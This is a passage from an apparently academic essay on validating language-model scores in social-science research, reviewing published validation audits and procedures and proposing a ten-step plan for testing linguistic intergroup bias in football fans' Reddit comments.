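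The baseline is also imprecise. Hommel and Arslan's predicted correlations between scales were typically off by 0.16, so a prediction of 0.50 is compatible with observed correlations from about 0.2 to 0.8. A theory could be distinguished from the baseline only if it predicted a correlation very different from the one predicted from wording.

### Outside the range of the training data

A model can pass a test on unseen cases because they resemble its training cases. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examines this in studies that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use regression to predict people's responses from it.

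They illustrate the problem with an invented study of sleep loss and mental performance. If a regression learns from people with no sleep loss and people with severe loss, it can predict performance under moderate loss by placing it in between. If it learns from no loss and moderate loss, it has to extend the trend to severe loss, while a method based on similarity will predict something close to the moderate group. A theory that performance keeps falling predicts a worse result than the similarity method does, so only the second test can distinguish the two.

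Schlegelmilch and Dome then reanalysed a published dataset in which people had rated the severity of 777 diseases from short descriptions. When they held out a random third of the diseases, the predictions correlated about 0.7 with people's ratings, as in the original study. When they held out the diseases with the most extreme ratings, the predictions were far off and sometimes reversed the average trend.

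Good results on random held-out cases can also come from something unrelated to the theory. In a brain-scanning dataset, the researchers replaced the description of the task with prompts such as "This is trial 1". The regression's predictions for held-out trials still had a median correlation of about 0.6 with brain activity, because it had picked up the tendency of neighbouring trials to have similar activity. When the researchers tested it beyond the range it had learned from, the correlation was zero.

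The SD score is a proposed diagnostic for such failures. The researcher predicts the same cases with two regressions, one trained without those cases and one trained on them, and adds up the distances between predictions and data for each. The score is the first total divided by the second. If the totals are 300 and 100, the score is 3, so the predictions depend heavily on having seen those cases. A score near 1 means that the predictions are stable.

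Nearly every regression fits its training data better than new data, so scores somewhat above 1 are normal. Holding out the most extreme outcomes is also a harsh test, because a regression fitted without high ratings will tend to predict ratings that are too low. It would be fairer to compare the score for extreme cases with the score for a random third of the same data, and with that of a simple regression based on the theory. A reversed trend is more serious than a high score, since theories in social psychology usually predict a direction.

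These tests evaluated regressions on embeddings, and the encoders that Schlegelmilch and Dome name are small and old. The results do not show that a current model asked directly for a prediction would fail in the same way. But the reason for testing applies to any model, because researchers value a theory partly for what it predicts in conditions nobody has studied yet.

### What a match with a known finding allows

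GPT-4o reproduced the human effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on lives saved or lost in an epidemic. The scenario closely resembles one that psychology textbooks have reprinted for decades, so the match shows that the simulation can produce a familiar effect. This is a useful check on the procedure, because a failure would probably have meant that something was wrong with the prompt or the model.

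The match does not count as another replication, because the model may be reproducing the effect from reports of earlier replications. It also does not justify using the model's accuracy here to estimate its accuracy on a new scenario, as Brand and colleagues' toothpaste study shows. Like the models' "We are" sentences, the match cannot help a researcher choose between rival theories that predict the same effect.

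A stronger test would use a case where the theory, the wording and common sense point to different answers and nobody has published the result. If the model's answers then match the theory and people's do not, the model was probably repeating the theory. If people's answers match the theory, they support it, and matching answers from the model add little.

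## The validation steps that would justify a test

Published studies seldom check a model's scores in more than one way. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025 and found 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to score a social concept. Of the 50 measurement tasks in those papers, 47 coded data such as texts and three simulated survey respondents.

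In 29 of the 50 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four prompts stated what to include and exclude. The researchers reported no validation for 8 tasks, five of which supplied measurements for a paper's main study. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had only one kind of evidence, usually agreement with human labels or another existing measure. Some of these comparisons used very small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. If a model gets 45 of 50 posts right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

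The next most common kind of evidence was what Desai and colleagues call hypothesis validity, meaning that scores behave as a theory predicts. This can support a measure when the prediction is already well established, but not in a test of that same prediction, because the same evidence would be used both to validate the measure and to support the prediction.

The audit's two coders each read about half of the papers and one reviewed the other's work, so there is no measure of agreement between independent coders. Some classifications are debatable. For example, the audit counts a search for the validation data in a model's training text as a check of discriminant validity, though it is closer to a check for training leakage. Missing definitions are easier to spot, so the audit's finding about them is probably sound.

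Leaving a definition out of a prompt is not always a mistake. Halterman and Keith (2025), cited by Desai and colleagues, found that detailed definitions sometimes make a model perform worse. The paper still needs a definition, because without one nobody can tell whether a score is right.

### Four published procedures

Bunt and colleagues (2025) tested their procedure on real data in *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*. They gave GPT-4o three tasks: finding reported speech in diaries, finding requests for clarification on Reddit, and rating the harm described in complaints to British hospitals. For each task they had 1,500 hand-coded texts. They developed prompts on 500, reading the cases where the model and the coders disagreed, and ran the final prompts on the other 1,000.

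On the two simpler tasks, the model's weighted F1 in the final test was 0.89 to 0.91, but the many texts without the feature raise this score. The best prompt for reported speech had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.77, which give an F1 of 0.81 for reported speech alone. Two prompts for clarification requests had a weighted F1 of 0.91, but their precision and recall imply that one marked 17% more comments than the coders did and the other 30% fewer. A researcher comparing how often two communities ask for clarification could not have used weighted F1 to choose between the prompts.

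The model did worse at rating harm. Its ratings matched the coders' exactly in only about a third of complaints, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.57 at best. Adding a fuller definition and examples lowered kappa to 0.49. The model often rated how ill the patient was instead of how much harm the hospital's mistakes had done. It hardly ever chose "no harm", which the human coders chose regularly.

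Bunt and colleagues also changed their terms to suit the model. When they replaced the technical name for clarification requests with the everyday one, F1 in development rose from 0.61 to 0.77. This is useful if both names refer to the same thing, but a team could drift towards whatever the model already does well. The risk was real in the diary task, because the first author coded the texts after discussing the coding with GPT as well as with colleagues, so the human labels were not fully independent of the program they were meant to check. Bunt and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop.

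In *From Traces to Measures*, Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure three properties of an attitude from a tweet: how certain the writer is, how important the topic is to them, and how far the attitude rests on moral conviction. They turned 19 items from existing questionnaires, such as whether the writer's position "is based on moral principle", into prompts and had GPT-3.5 Instruct rate its agreement with each item for 4,063 tweets. The 77,197 prompts cost about $15.

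Simons and colleagues then checked which items rise and fall together. The theory implied three groups, but they found five. One group mixed moral items with items about being certain that one's view is correct, so the model did not clearly separate two constructs that psychologists distinguish. They kept 12 of the 19 items and tested them on other tweets. Internal consistency, the agreement among items on the same scale, was good (0.82 to 0.87).

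The check against outside evidence was less successful. People had already labelled each tweet as supporting a target, opposing it or taking no stance, and strongly held attitudes should appear more often in tweets that take a stance. All three scores were higher for supporting tweets than for neutral ones, and did better than a single prompt asking whether the writer felt strongly. For opposing tweets, no score was higher than for neutral ones, and moral conviction was significantly lower. The scores may have captured how positive a tweet was about its target, or opposition may be a poor sign of a strong attitude. We can't tell which without ratings from people to compare with the scores. The reliability check alone gave no reason to doubt the scores.

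The other two procedures are general guides. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for authors and reviewers. It requires researchers to share code and prompts, compare outputs with human data where possible, and explain how they handled faulty replies. Preregistration, a public record of the study plan made beforehand, is optional. The primer also recommends checking whether a model's errors correlate with the variable under study. One older model rated "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62 for toxicity and "I am a tall person" 0.03, which would distort a study of how disabled people talk online.

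The primer suggests that researchers could replace preregistration with evidence that the model's errors are unrelated to the predictor. That is a weak substitute when people code only a small sample. In the primer's example, people code 100 of 1,000 responses and the model codes the rest if its accuracy is high enough. If the model miscoded 5% of one group's texts and 15% of another's, a test on 50 texts from each group would miss the difference more often than not.

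In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) turns the dual-validity framework into a six-stage workflow, with a table of the evidence each use of a model requires. Lin also insists on repeat runs even at temperature zero, since server changes and silent updates can alter the output. Researchers can continue until the average score is precise enough, for instance to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale, rather than use a fixed number of runs. If replies vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, that takes about nine runs.

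| Procedure | Main contribution | Steps missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bunt and colleagues | Separate texts for developing and testing prompts; reading the disagreements | Discriminant validity, errors by group, correction |
| Simons and colleagues | Several prompts per construct; checks against outside evidence | Errors by group, correction |
| Abdurahman and colleagues' checklist | Sharing materials; changes in models; faulty replies | Discriminant validity, correction |
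| Lin's checklist | Matching evidence to the claim; repeat runs and rewordings | Errors by group, correction |

Reporting checklists standardise what researchers disclose but, as Lin points out, do not settle what evidence a claim needs. A paper could therefore disclose everything about a measure that has never been validated. Feuerriegel and others published a checklist for behavioural science in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, but publication does not make it mandatory, and Desai and colleagues were still urging journals that year to write reporting rules.

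### Ten steps, applied to one hypothesis

The following procedure combines these guides with human-data correction. Nobody has carried it out, and its thresholds are judgments that another team could reasonably set differently. It would test the linguistic intergroup bias on comments that American football fans post on their own team's Reddit forum, the source Govindarajan and colleagues used.

Football suits the hypothesis because fans of both teams describe the same plays. The official record shows whether a play was good, such as a touchdown pass, or bad, such as a fumble or a penalty, so neither the writer nor the model has to judge it. Each description would get an abstractness score from 1 (a descriptive action verb) to 4 (an adjective).

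#### 1. Define the construct and the result that would count against the theory

A team that has not written down what would count against its theory can fit almost any result to it. Here the prediction is an interaction, which the team can calculate from four averages:

(own team's good plays − own team's bad plays) − (rival's good plays − rival's bad plays)

The hypothesis predicts a positive interaction. The team would also set the smallest value it cares about, say 0.2. An interaction of that size would appear if fans used an adjective instead of a descriptive verb in one in thirty descriptions of their own team's good plays and one in thirty descriptions of the rival's bad plays. A 95% interval entirely below 0.2 would be evidence against a bias large enough to matter.

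The codebook has to include rules for hard cases, such as "he's a thug", since Semin and Fiedler's four categories do not include nouns. The team would give 20 difficult sentences to two outsiders and finish this step when both sort at least 18 as the team intended. If the outsiders still fall short after three revisions of the codebook, the construct is too unclear to test.

#### 2. Draw and code a human sample

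Every later check uses the human labels as its standard, so the team should examine them as closely as the model's labels. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *The repeated adjustment of measurement protocols method for developing high-validity text classifiers*, criticize the usual practice of evaluating hand coding and the program separately.

Two coders who support neither team would label each description, with team and player names hidden so that they cannot tell whose side the writer is on. They would practise on batches of 50. If kappa were still below 0.7 after three batches, the researchers would stop and return to the codebook. Collins and Boyd's coders reached 0.86 for abstractness, so 0.7 is a realistic minimum.

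The coders would then label 200 randomly chosen descriptions for developing the prompt. Later, they would label a separate random sample of 1,600 for the test, with 400 for each combination of team and type of play. Each writer would contribute only one description, so that a few prolific fans don't dominate the samples. The researchers would set these numbers in advance and not add descriptions after seeing a result.

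#### 3. Fix the model and the prompt

Baumann and colleagues showed that choosing a model or prompt after seeing which one supports the hypothesis can produce nearly any conclusion. The team would therefore compare at most six prompts, some with short definitions and some with long ones, on the 200 development descriptions and keep the prompt whose scores correlate best with the coders'. It would then publicly register the model version, settings, prompt and analysis.

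If the best correlation is below 0.5, the model adds little information, and the team would do better to drop it and code about 3,100 descriptions by hand. The team delays the main coding until this point so that it knows whether to use the model.

The plan must also specify how to handle the model's refusals. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded texts that set off a content filter. If fans swear more about rivals, doing the same here would remove more descriptions from one group than from the other. Instead, the team would resubmit each refused description up to three times and have coders label any that the model still refuses. If the model refuses more than 2% of the development descriptions, the team would choose another model.

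#### 4. Check repeat runs, rewordings and other models

Abdurahman and colleagues' primer cites a case in which changing only the punctuation and spacing of an answer template shifted accuracy by 76 percentage points. To check for this sensitivity, the team would run the chosen prompt five times on the development descriptions, reword it in five ways, and try it on two models from other developers. If fewer than 90% of the labels stay the same when the wording changes, the team would average the scores from the five wordings. It would not add further variants.

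These checks matter less once the team corrects its estimate. The correction uses the same human labels for all three models, so the corrected estimates should be close. The team would report all three and treat the registered one as its main result.

#### 5. Check convergent and discriminant validity

A model can agree with human coders by relying on a surface cue. In this test, it is most likely to confuse the construct with positive or negative feeling, or with how much detail a comment contains. Low and colleagues add that a model can predict human labels well and still miss many of the ways people express the construct.

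The team would write 100 sentences, with 25 each of abstract praise, abstract blame, concrete praise and concrete blame. Some abstract sentences would be full of detail, and some concrete ones would have little. The team would use only sentences on which both coders agreed. The model would pass if it correctly classified at least 22 of the 25 sentences in each set as abstract or concrete. If it failed, the team could revise the prompt once and test it on 100 new sentences before using any of the main sample. If it failed again, the team would code by hand.

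Dividing the construct into smaller questions, as Pita does, could help with the revision. Each of Semin and Fiedler's criteria would have its own question.

#### 6. Compare errors across the hypothesis variable

For each of the 1,600 descriptions in the main sample, the team would subtract the model's score from the coders' score, then calculate the same interaction for these errors to see whether they are differential.

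Suppose that abstractness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the model's scores correlate 0.7 with the coders'. This check would then miss an error interaction of 0.2, as large as the effect the team is looking for, about a quarter of the time. The team should therefore apply the correction whatever the result, and use the check to understand the errors. It could read the 50 largest disagreements, but it should not change the prompt afterwards, because the sample would no longer be independent of the instrument.

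#### 7. Correct the estimate

The team would combine the 1,600 human labels with the model's scores for 80,000 other descriptions, using the weighted version of prediction-powered inference. With a correlation of 0.7 between human labels and model scores, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.072, compared with 0.10 from the human labels alone. The study would then detect a true interaction of 0.2 about 79% of the time, instead of about half the time. Coders would need to label about 3,100 descriptions to reach the same precision without the model.

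This arithmetic treats the descriptions as independent, but they are not quite independent because many are of the same play. The team should calculate the standard error from differences between games and expect it to be somewhat larger.

The team would run this analysis once. An interval wholly above zero supports the predicted pattern, and one wholly below 0.2 counts against it. If the interval includes both values, the study is inconclusive, and the next step is to collect a new sample.

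#### 8. Run a control where no effect should appear

If the procedure finds a bias where none can exist, the main result can't be trusted. As a free control, the researchers would randomly shuffle which team each writer supports, repeat the full analysis 1,000 times, and count the results significant at the 5% level. Chance should produce about 50. More than 64 would mean the standard errors are too small, and the researchers would have to fix them before looking at the real result.

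Shuffling tests the statistics but not the instrument. To test the instrument, coders could label 400 descriptions from news-agency reports of the same games, with the home team treated as the writer's own. A reporter writing for the whole country has no side to favour, so the interaction should be close to zero. With 400 labels, however, this control would reliably detect a false effect only if it were about 0.4 or larger.

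#### 9. Archive everything

The model version is part of the instrument, so other teams cannot check a study unless they can rerun it on the same version. The primer cites tests in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Desai and colleagues found that researchers explained how they turned replies into scores for only six of the 50 tasks.

The archive would contain the prompts, raw replies, refusals, query dates, human labels, codebook and code. A model with downloadable weights is preferable because the team can archive it too. Someone outside the team would then recompute the estimate from the saved replies and rerun 500 descriptions through the model. The step is complete when the recomputed estimate matches the original and at least 95% of the new labels match the original ones.

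#### 10. Confirm claims about people with people

The first nine steps could establish that fans' comments show the predicted wording, but not that fans write this way to protect their group. Maass, Milesi and colleagues found that people also describe expected behaviour more abstractly, so fans may use this wording simply because they expect their own team to play well.

Researchers could separate the explanations by recruiting 350 fans of two rival teams and having each describe eight clips of good and bad plays. Half would first read something that belittles their team, like the threats in the earlier experiments with hunters and environmentalists. The fans would also rate how typical each play was of the team that made it. If protecting the group matters, the threat should increase the bias even for equally typical plays. With 175 fans in each half, the study would detect a difference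 of 0.3 standard deviations about 80% of the time. The researchers would recruit all 350 fans before analysing any answers, and coders could label the 2,800 descriptions by hand.

### Claims about texts and claims about minds

The tenth step is necessary only for a claim about minds. The conclusion that fans describe their rivals' mistakes in more abstract words is a claim about texts, and the coders' labels are suitable evidence for it. In Lin's table, a model used to code text does not need evidence that its scores have the internal structure the theory predicts, or evidence about how it reaches its answers. I would be more hesitant to drop the second requirement when a surface cue could produce the expected result, which is why the fifth step includes test sentences.

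For a claim about what writers feel, the human data would have to be the writers' own reports from the start.

Claims that rest on simulated participants need the most evidence of the three. Lin requires researchers to show that the model's answers correspond to those of a defined human population. Before comparing the model's average score with people's, they must also show that the questionnaire works the same way for both, since otherwise the averages are not comparable.

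### What a small team can afford

Most of the ten steps cost little money. Scoring 80,000 descriptions with three models takes 240,000 prompts, which would cost under $50 at the price Simons and colleagues paid, though newer models and longer prompts could cost many times more. Defining the construct, registering the plan, shuffling the labels and archiving mainly take time and care.

Hand coding is the most time-consuming step. At a minute per description, two coders would need about 60 hours for the 1,800 descriptions. Bunt and colleagues acknowledge that the time this takes makes their method less suitable for small projects. A small team could have one coder label everything and the second label a random fifth, which cuts the time to 36 hours but leaves more coding errors in the hand-coded standard. The team could also halve the main sample to 800, but it would then reliably detect only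 interactions of about 0.28 or more. The news-agency control and the experiment with fans can wait for a later study, provided the team limits its conclusion to texts.

A small team that skips some steps should keep the random human-coded sample and the correction. The other checks alone can show that a model is consistent and usually right, but not that its remaining errors are unrelated to the hypothesis. A team with only a few thousand texts can leave the model out and code a random sample by hand.
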